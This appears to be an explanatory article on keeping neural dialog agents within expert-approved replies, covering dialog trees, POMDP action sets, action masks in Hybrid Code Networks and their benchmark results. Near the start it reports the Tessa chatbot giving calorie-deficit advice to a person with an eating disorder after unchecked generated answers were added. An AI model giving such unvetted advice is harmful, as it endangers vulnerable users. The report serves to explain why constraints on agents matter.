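# Keeping neural dialog agents within expert-approved responses: action sets, action masks and converted dialog trees

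## Why do subject experts want to fix what a dialog agent can say?

A task-oriented dialog agent is a program that helps a person complete a task through conversation, such as booking a flight, resetting a password or finding out what to do about a missed dose of medicine. In a neural dialog agent, a neural network makes some or all of the decisions. A neural network is a mathematical model with many numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts using examples.

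A clumsy reply from a dialog agent usually wastes only a little of the user's time, but in a sensitive domain, such as medicine or law, a wrong answer can seriously harm the user. Someone therefore has to take responsibility for each reply, usually a subject expert such as a nurse, lawyer or administrator who knows the field but seldom writes programs. Subject experts want an agent that can handle ordinary typed language but sends users only what the experts have approved. These goals conflict, because an agent with a handful of fixed texts is easy to approve but poor at conversation, while one that composes its own sentences converses well but can produce text nobody has checked.

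Subject experts want to write a dialog agent's responses themselves because it can take knowledge of the field to recognize harmful advice. Researchers built Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, with money from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) and gave it a limited number of prewritten responses. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the company that operated Tessa later added a feature that composed new, unchecked answers with generative AI. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa and was advised to run a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. Maxwell observed that the advice might sound harmless to most people, but that for someone with an eating disorder a focus on weight loss feeds the illness. NEDA took the chatbot down less than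 24 hours after she sent in screenshots. The company said that NEDA's contract covered the new feature, but NEDA said that nobody had told it about the change.

### From a user's message to a reply

Task-oriented agents usually have four parts, which *A Survey on Dialog Management* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2020) lists as language understanding, state tracking, policy and language generation. In *Approaches for Dialog Management in Conversational Agents*, Harms, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2019) trace the request "Book a flight to Amsterdam" through these parts. The understanding part extracts an intent (to book a flight) and fills a slot, a named blank that takes a value (here the destination, Amsterdam). The state tracker adds both to the dialog state, a running record of what the conversation has established. The dialog policy then decides what the agent does next. The departure city is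 still missing, so the policy chooses to ask for it, and the generation part puts the question into words.

The policy selects an action, which is one thing the agent can do in a turn, such as sending a text or querying a database. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, describe early commercial policies as very simple. The agent asked questions until all the slots were full, queried the database and reported the result. A more careful policy also depends on the understanding component's confidence. If confidence is low, the agent asks the user to repeat; if it is middling, the agent asks "Is that correct?" or includes its interpretation in the next question; if it is very high, the agent moves on.

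The simplest agents word their replies using action templates, which are prepared responses with slots for values, such as "Your appointment is on [date]". Others use free generation, in which a language model writes the text the user sees. With templates, whoever writes them and controls the policy controls nearly everything the user reads.

Fixing what an agent can say does not remove every risk, because an approved response can still reach the wrong person. Dai and colleagues note that industry favors the four-part design because people can inspect it, but that errors accumulate from one part to the next. If a patient types "14 hours" and the understanding part records 4, the patient will get an answer that an expert wrote for somebody else, even if every later part works perfectly.

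### Question-and-answer lists

An expert who wants full control over the text can write answers to a list of common questions and have a program match each user's question to the closest one. Väth, Vanderlyn and Vu (2023) consider this option in *Conversational Tree Search* for complicated procedures such as insurance and travel reimbursement. Users with a precise question get an answer immediately, and the expert knows every answer they could receive.

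Problems arise when the right answer depends on the user's circumstances. A traveler's daily allowance, for example, may vary with the destination and the length of the trip. A single entry that covers all the cases is long and hard to follow, but separate entries are so similar that the program is more likely to match the wrong one. If it displays several candidates, the user has to pick. People new to a procedure also often cannot ask a precise question.

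Missed doses of medicine cause the same problem. If the advice depends on which of two medicines the patient takes and on whether the dose is slightly or very late, the list needs four entries that differ in only a few words. "I forgot my tablet" fits all four equally well, and the program cannot ask which one applies.

### Hand-built dialog trees

A dialog tree, which is an expert's plan of a conversation, supplies the missing questions. Its nodes contain texts, and the links between them are labeled with the user's possible answers. The tree below is invented for illustration, including its medicines and advice. Each row is one complete path from the opening question to an answer.

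| "What is your question about?" | "Which medicine?" | "How many hours late?" | Answer the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | – | – | "Take the dose printed on your label." |
| Side effects | – | – | "Here are the common side effects, and when to call us." |
| Missed dose | A | Under 12 | "Take the missed dose of A now." |
| Missed dose | A | 12 and more | "Leave out the missed dose of A." |
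| Missed dose | B | Under 12 | "Take the missed dose of B now, with food." |
| Missed dose | B | 12 and more | "Call the clinic before you take any more B." |

The tree has six walks and ten nodes: the opening question, the question about the medicine, six answers, and the question about hours twice, once under each medicine. The question about hours has to be repeated because a plain tree stores only the user's current position. Working trees are much larger. Experts drew one for the travel-reimbursement agent of Väth and colleagues that has 123 nodes and is up to 32 levels deep. It may also contain loops back to earlier nodes, so strictly it is a graph.

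Experts can draw dialog trees without programming. Shukla, Liden and colleagues (2020), in *Conversation Learner*, mention drag-and-drop tools from Microsoft, Google, IBM and others, whose users include business owners and subject experts. A hand-built tree needs no training data and, according to the comparison by Harms and colleagues, gives its author complete control over the flow of the conversation.

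A dialog tree works poorly when the user's reply fits none of the links. The agent usually responds with a message such as "I didn't understand", and the user must rephrase or start again. Shukla and colleagues print a customer-support dialog in which the rule-based agent repeats its previous question. Adding more links helps only a little, because there are many possible unexpected replies, each of them rare, and many require a jump to an unrelated part of the tree. Users who know exactly what they want also complain that they must still answer every question on the way to their node.

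### Models trained on dialogs

Developers can also leave the decisions to a model that learns from recorded conversations. In an end-to-end model, a single network maps the dialog so far to the next reply, with no hand-written parts in between. Other designs train only the policy.

Suppose an agent's action set, the complete list of actions written for it, is the nine different texts in the missed-dose tree. A user types "I forgot my tablet last night". A learned policy turns this message into a probability distribution over actions, which gives each of the nine a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. It might give 0.85 to "Which medicine?", 0.08 to the answer about side effects, 0.04 to the answer about doses, and divide the remaining 0.03 among the other six. In normal use the agent takes the action with the highest probability. Networks of the usual design give every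 action a probability above zero, so the learned policy alone can make a dangerous answer unlikely but never rule it out.

Supervised learning is one of the two main ways developers get the network to assign good probabilities to actions. They collect examples that each pair a conversation up to some point with the action a person judged right at that point. The training program then adjusts the weights until the network puts high probability on those actions. Developers hope the network will also do well on phrasings outside the examples, so that "didn't take my pill yesterday" leads to "Which medicine?" although nobody wrote a rule for it.

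Reinforcement learning doesn't need a list of right actions. The agent tries different actions over many conversations and receives a reward, a number that measures how well each conversation went. In *Hybrid Code Networks*, Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that places phone calls. A dialog earned 1 if the agent completed the call and 0 if it failed, and each additional turn by the agent multiplied the reward for a success by 0.95. Under the same scheme, a correct answer about doses in the missed-dose tree would earn 0.95, because the agent takes two turns to reach it. A correct answer about a missed dose takes four turns, so it would earn 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. After each dialog, the training program compares the reward with a recent average and makes the actions in that dialog more likely if the reward was above average, or less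 likely if it was below.

An agent that learns by trial will try bad actions too, so it should not learn on patients. Williams and colleagues trained their agent with a user simulator, a program that plays the user. Around ten hand-set probabilities governed how often the simulated caller ignored a question, volunteered extra information or gave up.

Learned models are flexible with language, but their drawbacks are especially serious in sensitive domains. Williams and colleagues point out that an end-to-end model may need thousands of dialogs to learn a simple operation such as sorting a list of search results, which a programmer can write in a few lines. Harms and colleagues give a lower figure of around 500 conversations for acceptable results with one type of network, but a clinic or legal advice office starting a new service has none. Even with enough data, experts cannot easily find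 out why a trained network succeeds in one case and fails in another. Harms and colleagues conclude that the developer of an end-to-end network can control the flow of conversation only by choosing the training dialogs.

Large language models, which are first trained on vast amounts of general text, have made new agents much easier to build. But in *Towards a Zero-Data, Controllable, Adaptive Dialog System*, Väth, Vanderlyn and Vu (2024) judged them especially unsuitable for legal and medical use, because controlling the text they generate remained an open problem. A recent medical review, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, also warns that their answers may change with the wording of a prompt or an update of the model.

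### Wording, order and conditions

An expert may want to control an agent's wording, the order of its steps, or the conditions for each response, and may care about one of these much more than another. Control over wording means that users read only sentences the expert has approved, such as "Leave out the missed dose of A" in the missed-dose tree. Control over order means that the expert decides which step comes before which. In the same tree, the agent asks about the medicine before it asks about the hours. Control over conditions means that a response can appear only when certain facts hold. For example, users should see the sentence about leaving out the dose only if they take medicine A and are at least 12 hours late.

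The team of paramedics, nurses and doctors who write NHS Pathways, the question tree behind England's NHS 111 medical phone line, exercise all three. Call handlers without clinical qualifications put the team's questions to callers. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device* explains that questions about life-threatening symptoms come first, so that a caller who needs an ambulance gets one early. The online version follows the same order, and the NHS tells its users that a longer series of questions usually points to a less serious problem.

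The conditions and wording in NHS Pathways change from one release to the next. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways system update clinical release note release 47.2.0* describes a change for patients aged 16 and over who have recently had a fit. Those who are "not sure" whether stroke symptoms began within the last 10 hours now get the same ambulance response as those who answer "yes". In the same release, clinicians reworded a question about a rash that can signal blood poisoning. Senior clinicians from the medical Royal Colleges independently oversee the system, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*.

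The value of fixed wording depends on the record of who approved it. Months before its calorie advice, Tessa had told the head of another eating-disorder charity to choose "healthy" snacks over a bag of chips. The operating company's founder told Michigan Public that this message came from the prewritten script, not from generative AI. The psychologist who helped lead the original team denied that the team had written it.

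The older designs differ in which of these wishes they satisfy. A question-and-answer list fixes the wording, and order doesn't apply to it. An expert can write a condition into an answer ("if you are less than 12 hours late..."), but then the user has to check it instead of the program. An end-to-end model guarantees none of the three. A dialog tree provides all of them, but it ties conditions to order because the user can only satisfy an answer's condition by following the path to that answer. A patient who opens with "I'm 14 hours late with medicine A" has already supplied every fact that the fourth answer in the table requires, but still has to answer all three questions in a plain tree.

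Experts can set conditions on what an agent does without fixing the order of the whole conversation. Williams and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers must log in before they can retrieve account information. The bank needs that condition to hold every time, whatever else the customer and the agent have discussed. An expert who writes down only conditions like this lets a learned policy otherwise choose the order of the conversation.

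## How can hand-written rules limit the choices of a learning agent?

*Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems* (Williams, 2008) describes a way to impose conditions like the bank's on a learning agent. A hand-written program runs alongside a learned policy. At each turn, the program lists the actions it allows, and the policy picks the listed action with the highest estimated value. Jason Williams, who later helped design the Hybrid Code Network, developed the method for telephone agents, which often misrecognized what callers said.

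### Speech errors and the belief state

*A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reports that speech recognizers of the period got 20–30% of answers wrong on all but simple tasks. In commercial AT&T systems, they correctly recognized 92.1% of replies to yes/no questions, but only 77.6% of replies that named a city and state. Recognizers also give each guess a confidence score, but some wrong guesses score high and some right ones score low, so any cutoff accepts some errors and rejects some correct answers.

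A single recognition error can derail a call. Williams reprints a conversation where a caller gave a flight-booking agent their name and the recognizer returned "Athens in Akron". The agent asked whether the caller meant Athens in Georgia or in Greece. When the caller answered "Neither", the agent apologized and asked again, and the caller eventually had to start over.

Researchers responded by modeling dialog as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of a series of decisions made without seeing the true situation. The hidden state includes what the caller wants. The agent receives only observations, here the recognizer's guesses. Instead of settling on one interpretation, it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state. After action a and observation o, the agent computes the new belief in each state s′ from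 the old belief b:

b′(s′) = k · P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum is the probability of s′ before the agent considers the new observation. P(o | s′, a) is the chance of observing o if s′ is true, and k rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

*Spoken dialog systems as an application of POMDPs* (Williams, 2010) gives an example in which a caller wants to save or delete something, such as a message. If the caller wants to save it, the recognizer returns "save" with probability 0.7, "delete" with 0.1 and a mumble with 0.2. Suppose the error rates are the same when the caller wants to delete it, and both wishes are equally likely at first. One "delete" from the recognizer then raises the belief that the caller wants to delete to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875, and a second raises it to 0.98.

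The agent earns 5 points for the right action and loses 1 for each question. It loses 10 if it wrongly saves the message and 20 if it wrongly deletes it. After hearing "delete" once, deleting immediately earns 0.875 × 5 − 0.125 × 20, or about 1.9 points on average, while asking again and then acting as well as possible earns about 2.6. After hearing "save" once, saving immediately earns about 3.1 points, while asking again earns about 2.8. The best policy is therefore to ask again before deleting but not before saving, even without a hand-written rule for either case.

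These averages are examples of the total future reward that a value function, Q(b, a), estimates for taking action a in belief state b. A standard POMDP agent's policy is to take the action with the highest value.

### From one action to a set of actions

A conventional controller works without rewards. It keeps a dialog state n, which might record the last name it recognized and whether the caller has confirmed it. A dialog designer writes two functions by hand. G(n) = a gives the action for the current state, and F(n, o) = n′ gives the next state after observation o. The designer can write G so that the agent always verifies a password before it grants access to an account. A standard POMDP has no obvious place for such a rule, because the optimizer may choose any action at any time, such as printing a plane ticket before asking where the passenger is leaving from.

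Williams ran the two systems in parallel and changed G so that it returns a set of allowed actions instead of one. Each turn then has four steps:

1. G(n) lists M allowed actions and gives each one a general label. "From Boston?" and "From New York?", for instance, can share the label "confirm origin".
2. A function H(b, n) condenses the belief state and the controller's state into a short list of features, x. One feature might be the probability of the most likely city.
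3. The value function rates only the allowed actions, using their labels â₁ to âₘ, where m = M. The agent selects the action whose number is m* = argmax Q(x, âₘ), which means the value of m from 1 to M that makes Q largest.
4. The agent carries out that action and updates its belief from the caller's reply. F then moves the controller to its next state, taking into account which action the agent took.

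Suppose a caller asks a bank's agent to transfer money but hasn't given a password. The value function might give 12 to "transfer the money", 9 to "ask for the password" and 4 to "ask the caller to repeat the request". An unrestricted agent would transfer the money. In Williams's design, G leaves the transfer off the list until the controller has recorded a verified password, so the agent asks for the password.

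Designers also keep control of the wording. AT&T's patent *System and method for generating manually designed and automatically optimized spoken dialog systems* describes an agent that first asks "First and last name" and, if it must ask again, "Sorry, name please?" Both prompts have the same label, so the designer can fit each one to its place in the conversation while the agent learns a value function for one action instead of two. But G and F are computer code, so a nurse or lawyer would usually need a programmer to write them.

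### Why not penalize forbidden actions?

Designers could instead allow every action and subtract points when the agent breaks a rule. Williams objected that a penalty expresses a preference, while the designer wants a constraint. Penalties also complicate the design of the hidden states, and dialog designers are not used to expressing rules as numbers.

The rewards in Williams's own test system, a voice dialer that connects callers to AT&T employees, illustrate the problem. The dialer gains 20 points for a correct transfer, loses 20 for a wrong one and loses 1 for each action. Checking the name before a transfer loses 1 point and can at best turn a loss of 20 into a gain of 20. If the most likely name has a 98% chance of being right, the check gains at most 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 points, less than the 1 point it loses. The best policy under these rewards is therefore to skip it. A company that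 wants every caller to hear the name first would have to add a penalty for unconfirmed transfers that outweighs anything the agent could gain by skipping the check. Even then, an agent with inaccurate value estimates might skip it. *VAM* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in chess, likewise states formally that a finite penalty only discourages forbidden actions, and that the best policy is certain to give them zero probability only as the penalty goes to infinity.

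Later work on reinforcement learning found that penalties also make it harder for agents to learn. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared penalties with action masks, which are lists of ones and zeros used to set the probability of every forbidden action to zero. Masking still worked well as the number of forbidden actions grew, but agents trained with penalties sometimes struggled to earn even their first reward.

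*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason to use action masks. In its example, an agent has to walk along a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so training keeps lowering its probability there. The same network weights also determine what the agent does at the staircase, so "descend" becomes unlikely there too, before the agent has ever reached it. The paper proves that this probability can shrink exponentially during training, and confirms the effect in computer games. A bank's agent might similarly learn to avoid transfers if it were penalized for attempting them early in every call.

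In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) add that a penalty mixes two kinds of information. Whether a rule permits an action is a fixed fact, which an agent needs to learn only once, but rewards vary by chance. Their work concerns cases where checking the rule takes a lot of computation, such as simulating whether a building design meets its constraints, whereas checking whether a caller has given a password takes very little.

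Hard rules generally have to stay in place after training. Zabounidis and colleagues found that when agents were trained with masks in the usual way, their performance collapsed once the masks were removed, although Huang and Ontañón's agents still behaved usefully without masks. Williams avoided the problem by running the controller during every call.

### The voice dialer experiment

AT&T's research lab already had a hand-written voice dialer with a directory of 50,000 employees, and it received calls every day. Williams used transcripts of 320 calls to build models of callers' behavior and the speech recognizer's errors. These models updated the belief state, and a user simulator supplied the dialogs for training and testing.

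The rules allowed the dialer only to ask for a name on the first turn. After recognizing one, it could ask again or confirm it. It could ask for a city and state only if several employees shared the name, and for the type of phone only if the person had both an office phone and a cellphone. It could transfer the call only after attempting confirmation, though it could still misrecognize the caller's answer.

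Williams compared three agents: the old hand-written dialer, a learner restricted by these rules, and a learner that could take any action at any turn. Both learners trained on simulated dialogs in which the agent chose at random among the actions available to it. A program used these dialogs to estimate what tended to follow each action, and then calculated the values. Williams varied the number of training dialogs from 10 to 10,000, tested each policy on 1,000 more simulated dialogs, and repeated the process ten times for each number.

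With enough training, the restricted and unrestricted learners completed about the same share of calls, and both completed more than the hand-written dialer. The restricted learner needed far fewer training dialogs, and its results varied less from run to run. It didn't use training dialogs to try pointless actions, such as asking for the city of someone whose name was unique. *Demonstration of a POMDP Voice Dialer* (Williams, 2008) reports an improvement over the hand-written dialer from 92% to 97% of tasks completed, with calls of about the same length.

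The rules made learning faster and more reliable, but did not raise the completion rate that the learners eventually reached. The experiment can't show how much of the gain over the old dialer came from learning to choose actions, because both learners also had the belief state, while the old dialer tracked only the most recently recognized name. That difference could matter, since the belief state can combine evidence from repeated attempts. In a demonstration call, a caller said "Junlan Feng" twice, and the belief state combined the two low-confidence recognition results. A learned policy doesn't always outperform a baseline. Of six other systems that Williams listed in the 2010 talk, five completed more tasks with the learned policy, but the sixth system's completion rate fell from 84% to 75%.

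Training and testing on the same simulator probably inflated the learners' results. Williams warns in the 2010 chapter that a policy trained on an overly simple simulated user can do well with that user but very badly with real people. Williams installed one of the restricted policies on the lab's phone system and began collecting data from callers, but the chapter gives no results from those calls.

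Real callers did test the belief state in another AT&T agent, which gave bus times in Pittsburgh. In *An Empirical Evaluation of a Statistical Dialog System in Public Use*, Williams analyzed 742 calls from July and August 2010. The agent's designers wrote its policy by hand, so the calls don't show how well an agent learns to choose from an allowed set. Compared with taking the recognizer's first guess, the belief state raised accuracy from 50.6% to 52.6% for bus routes and from 71.7% to 80.3% for dates. But it lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 55.7% for locations and from 51.0% to 40.1% for times. Software bugs caused some of the errors, and poor starting probabilities caused others. The designers had assumed that places with more bus stops were more popular, so the airport, which had one stop but many interested callers, started with a very low probability.

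### When the rules mislead the learner

Williams identifies a weakness in the method. The value function uses only the features x, but the allowed set depends on the controller's full state n, which contains more information. Two calls can therefore have the same features even though the controller will later allow different actions. Suppose that asking for a name again leads to an average reward of 16 in one kind of call, but −4 in another because the controller will soon run out of permitted questions. If both kinds are equally common and have the same features, the value function will learn a value of about 6 for each. The agent will still obey every rule, but it may choose badly among the allowed actions. Designers can reduce the problem by adding the missing information to the features. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) lists an indication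 of the available actions among the features that such systems typically use.

Young and colleagues warn that designers may accidentally exclude the best action. More training can't correct this mistake, because the agent never tries a forbidden action and so never learns that it would have worked. For example, when two employees shared a name, Williams's dialer learned to tell them apart with a yes/no question. If a designer had assumed that the dialer should always ask for the city in such cases and made that a rule, it would never have discovered the yes/no question.

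Designers can look for such mistakes by also training an unrestricted agent in simulation, where its errors harm nobody. If the unrestricted agent does clearly better than the restricted one, a rule may be too strict. Williams's two learners reached about the same completion rate, which suggests that the dialer's rules did not exclude anything important, at least for simulated callers.

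## How does an action mask work in a neural dialog agent, and what did it gain?

In Williams's voice dialer, hand-written code listed the allowed actions and a learned policy rated only those. The Hybrid Code Network (HCN), a dialog agent that Williams and colleagues presented in 2017, reverses this order. Its neural network gives every action a probability, and an action mask then removes the forbidden ones. An HCN has four parts: a recurrent neural network, code that a developer writes for the field, a list of action templates, and a program that finds values such as names and dates in the user's text. *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning* (Williams and Zweig, 2016) described an earlier version that placed phone calls.

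### One turn of a Hybrid Code Network

Suppose a user of the missed-dose agent types "I forgot my tablet last night". An HCN would handle the message in eight steps:

1. The agent turns the text into numbers in two ways. A bag of words has one position for each word in the agent's vocabulary, with a 1 wherever the message contains that word. An utterance embedding averages ready-made lists of 300 numbers, one list per word, in which words with similar meanings have similar numbers. It helps the agent treat "pill" much like "tablet", even if the training dialogs contain only one of them.
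2. The extraction program searches the message for values. Here it finds neither a medicine nor a number of hours.
3. The developer's tracking code stores any new values, overwriting old ones, and works out the action mask from what it has stored. It can also supply context features, such as a 0 for "medicine known".
4. The agent joins all these numbers, the mask and its own last action into one long list and feeds it to the recurrent network. A recurrent network keeps a memory between turns, so its output can depend on the whole conversation.
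5. The network gives every action template a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.
6. The agent multiplies each probability by the matching one or zero in the mask. It then renormalizes the results, which means scaling them so that they add up to 1 again.
7. The agent takes the most probable action, except during reinforcement learning, when it draws one at random according to the probabilities.
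8. More of the developer's code fills the slots in the chosen template. If the action is a text, the user sees it. If it is a database query, the agent runs it and can add the results to the next turn's input.

The recurrent network's memory spares the developer from deciding by hand which facts about the conversation the policy should depend on, as designers of POMDP agents had to. An HCN learns what to keep from example dialogs. To test whether the memory mattered, Williams and Zweig trained a network without memory on 21 example dialogs. It couldn't learn to reproduce them all, because some turns that called for different actions differed only in what had happened earlier.

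### The mask formula

Let p(a) be the probability that the network gives to action a, and let m(a) be the action's one or zero in the mask. The probability after masking is

p′(a) = m(a) · p(a) / Σ m(b) · p(b)

where the sum runs over every action b in the action set.

In the missed-dose example, the developer might have written two rules. The agent may answer a missed-dose question only when it has recorded both the medicine and the number of hours, and it may give general dose information only to users who ask for it. The table applies these rules to the message "I forgot my tablet last night". For brevity, the table combines the four missed-dose answers into one action and leaves out side effects and the opening question. The probabilities are invented.

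| Action | Score | p(a) | m(a) | m(a) · p(a) | p′(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give an answer about the missed dose | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask which medicine | 1.79 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.667 |
| Ask how many hours late | 1.10 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.333 |
| Give dose information | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The allowed probabilities add up to 0.45, so the agent divides 0.30 and 0.15 by 0.45. With the mask, the agent asks which medicine it was, where otherwise it would have told the user what to do about the missed dose before finding out. The mask allows both questions because the agent needs both facts and the rules don't say which should come first, whereas a plain dialog tree would have fixed the order.

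Many programs apply the mask to the scores instead of the probabilities. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score z(a) and divides by the total:

p(a) = e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b)

For the scores in the table, the powers are about 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add to 20 and give the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. If the program first replaces the two forbidden scores with minus infinity, their powers become 0 and the other two stay at 6 and 3, so the allowed actions get probabilities of 6/9 and 3/9, or 0.667 and 0.333 as before. The two methods always agree because the total that softmax divides by appears in both the top and the bottom of the mask formula and cancels out.

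Programmers usually use a large negative number in place of negative infinity. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* gives −100,000,000 as an example, and e to that power is so small that an ordinary computer rounds it to zero. By comparison, e to the power of −20 is about two billionths, which is still above zero.

Multiplying the *scores* by the mask before softmax does not rule out forbidden actions. Pichl, Marek and colleagues (2020), in *Alquist 2.0*, describe such a step in a social chatbot they built for Amazon's 2018 Alexa Prize competition. As they describe it, the agent multiplies the network's output by ones and zeros and then applies softmax. A forbidden action would then have a score of 0, and e to the power of 0 is 1. In the missed-dose example, the four powers would be 1, 6, 3 and 1, so the forbidden answer would keep a probability of 1/11,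 or about 9%. If both allowed actions had negative scores, the forbidden ones would be more probable than the allowed ones. A developer who wants a guarantee that forbidden actions are never chosen needs to check the order of these steps in the code.

### What renormalization hides

In the example, the network put 55% of its probability on actions that the rules forbid, but the renormalized output doesn't show this. The question about the medicine would still have a probability of 0.667 if the network had put 97% on forbidden actions and divided the remaining 3% in the same proportion.

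This matters if a service uses the probabilities to decide when a person should take over. Suppose a clinic transfers the user to a nurse whenever the agent's best action has a probability below 0.5. The best allowed action has a probability of 0.30 before masking, which would trigger a transfer, but 0.667 after masking, so the agent continues the conversation itself.

Williams and Zweig found that their phone agent's low-scoring actions were more likely to be wrong. They trained the agent on about half of its example dialogs, tested it on the rest and repeated this ten times. The agent picked the wrong action in 107 of 697 turns, or about 15%, but 80% of the 20 actions with the lowest scores were wrong. A developer can keep more of this information by recording the sum of the allowed actions' probabilities, 0.45 in the example, before the agent renormalizes them.

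The formula fails if the mask contains only zeros, because the agent then divides zero by zero. Replacing scores with a large negative number can be worse, since the program may not report an error. If all four scores become −100,000,000, softmax treats them as equal and gives each forbidden action a probability of 0.25. Williams and Zweig avoided the problem by always allowing one harmless action. Their mask allowed any template whose slots the agent could fill, and "How can I help you?" has no slots. A medical agent could likewise always allow a transfer to a nurse.

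### What the network learns under a mask

A mask also changes training. After each example, the training program computes a gradient, which measures how much a small change in each score would affect the probability of the right action. With softmax, the gradient pushes the right action's score up by 1 minus its probability and every other score down by its own probability.

Suppose the expert's example dialog continues with "Which medicine?". Without a mask, training pushes the score for "Which medicine?" up by 0.70 and the other scores down by 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05. With the mask, it pushes the score for "Which medicine?" up by 0.333 and the score for the question about hours down by 0.333. The forbidden actions get no push because their probability is zero whatever their scores are.

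The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. In Huang and Ontañón's example, four actions have equal scores, and the agent tries the first and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradients are +0.75 for the first action's score and −0.25 for each of the others. If the mask forbids the third action, they are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Huang and Ontañón prove that these are the correct gradients for the masked agent, because in any given situation the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and the standard theory covers both cases.

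They also tested a shortcut in which the agent chooses from the masked probabilities but learns from the unmasked ones. On the largest map of a simple strategy game, agents using the shortcut needed 49% of the training time to master the task, compared with 18% for properly masked agents. With the shortcut, the policy also changed much more abruptly from one update to the next.

Another problem is that these updates use the logarithm of each probability, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Williams and Zweig therefore added a small constant to all the probabilities before each update. Supervised learning can run into the same problem if an expert's example dialog contains an action that the mask forbids at that point. Someone then has to find out whether the dialog or the rule is wrong.

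Because the mask stops training from correcting the scores of forbidden actions, the network doesn't have to learn what the rules already cover, but it may also never learn when those actions are appropriate. It could still give a premature answer a probability of 0.50 after any amount of masked training, although that number might drift because all the scores depend on shared weights. A high probability on a forbidden action is therefore a weaker sign of confusion in a network trained with a mask than in one trained without.

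This gap helps explain why the agents that Zabounidis and colleagues trained with masks did so badly without them. In one game, the average score fell from 45.6 points to −0.9. The network represented situations where an action was possible much like situations where it was impossible, with a correlation of about 0.8. When the researchers also trained the network to predict the mask, it averaged 48.8 points with the true mask and 43.2 with its own predictions.

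An HCN receives the mask as an input, so it has some information about which actions are allowed, but training does not push it to lower the scores of forbidden actions. If a software fault returned a mask full of ones, a medical agent might start giving answers too early, even after years of use without that mistake.

### Booking restaurants

Williams and colleagues first tested the HCN on two public sets of restaurant dialogs from *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (2016). A program generated all the dialogs in the first set, Task5. The second, Task6, contains conversations between paid volunteers and several versions of a spoken dialog system. Researchers had collected these conversations for a competition, the second Dialog State Tracking Challenge (DSTC2).

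The researchers reduced the system's replies to 16 templates for Task5 and 58 for Task6. They built the mask from common-sense rules. The agent could query the database only when it had the necessary details, could offer a restaurant only after receiving results, and could not ask for a detail it already had. All the code for the two tasks, including the mask, was about 250 lines of Python.

At each turn, the test program gave the agent the recorded conversation up to that point and counted its reply as correct only if it matched the recorded one exactly. The version of Task5 used here had restaurant details that never occurred in training. The HCN got every turn right with or without the mask, while the best earlier learned model got 96.0%. The mask substantially reduced the number of training dialogs the HCN needed, though. The perfect score is weak evidence of flexible conversation, because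 hand-written rules also score 100% on such regular dialogs. The templates and the tracking code probably explain much of the improvement over earlier models, because the network only had to choose a template and the code inserted the unfamiliar names.

On Task6 the mask slightly lowered the share of correct turns, while the share of entirely correct dialogs rose a little but stayed under 2%:

| HCN on Task6 | Correct turns, no mask | Correct turns, with mask | Correct dialogs, no mask | Correct dialogs, with mask |
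|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without embeddings | 54.0% | 53.1% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| With embeddings | 55.6% | 52.7% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

These differences are small, and Williams and colleagues don't report how much the Task6 results varied between training runs. But a sensible mask could plausibly lower the score, because the test rewards an agent for copying the recorded system, which didn't always follow common sense. For example, it sometimes told users, without checking the database, that no restaurant matched their request. If a rule forbids the recorded action, the masked agent loses the point however good its own reply is.

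The low scores for whole dialogs also make the agents look worse than they are. If an agent gets 55% of turns right and its errors are independent, it will get every turn right in a seven-turn dialog only about 1.5% of the time. The DSTC2 organizers had also deliberately used different dialog policies for the training and test conversations, so an agent that perfectly imitated the training system would still have lost points. The benchmark's creators wrote 28 rules by hand, and these also did poorly, matching 40.7% of replies in the data used for tuning and only 33.3% in the test. The HCN did better than all the earlier learned models, and it needed only about 200 training dialogs, instead of 1,618, to match them.

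### Customer support without a mask

Agents without a mask provide the strongest evidence that a network can choose well among texts written by experts. Microsoft's customer-support professionals wrote the rules and replies for its text-based support service. Williams and colleagues took real conversations about two problems, a forgotten password and an inaccessible account. The service had 7 different actions for the first problem and 16 for the second.

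The researchers read each conversation from the start and judged whether the service had chosen the best of its existing actions. When two choices seemed equally good, they counted the service's choice as correct. At the first mistake, they replaced the service's action with the right one and discarded the rest of the conversation, because they couldn't know how the customer would have responded to the new action. By this standard, the rules handled 64.9% of the test conversations about passwords without a mistake, and 42.1% of those about accounts.

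They then trained an HCN on some of the corrected conversations and compared it with the rules on others. Their measure, ΔP, is the share of test conversations in which the rules made a mistake before the HCN did, minus the share in which the HCN made one first. For example, if the rules made the first mistake in 20 of 60 conversations and the HCN did in 8, ΔP would be (20 − 8) / 60, or 0.2. The HCN overtook the rules after about 30 training dialogs.

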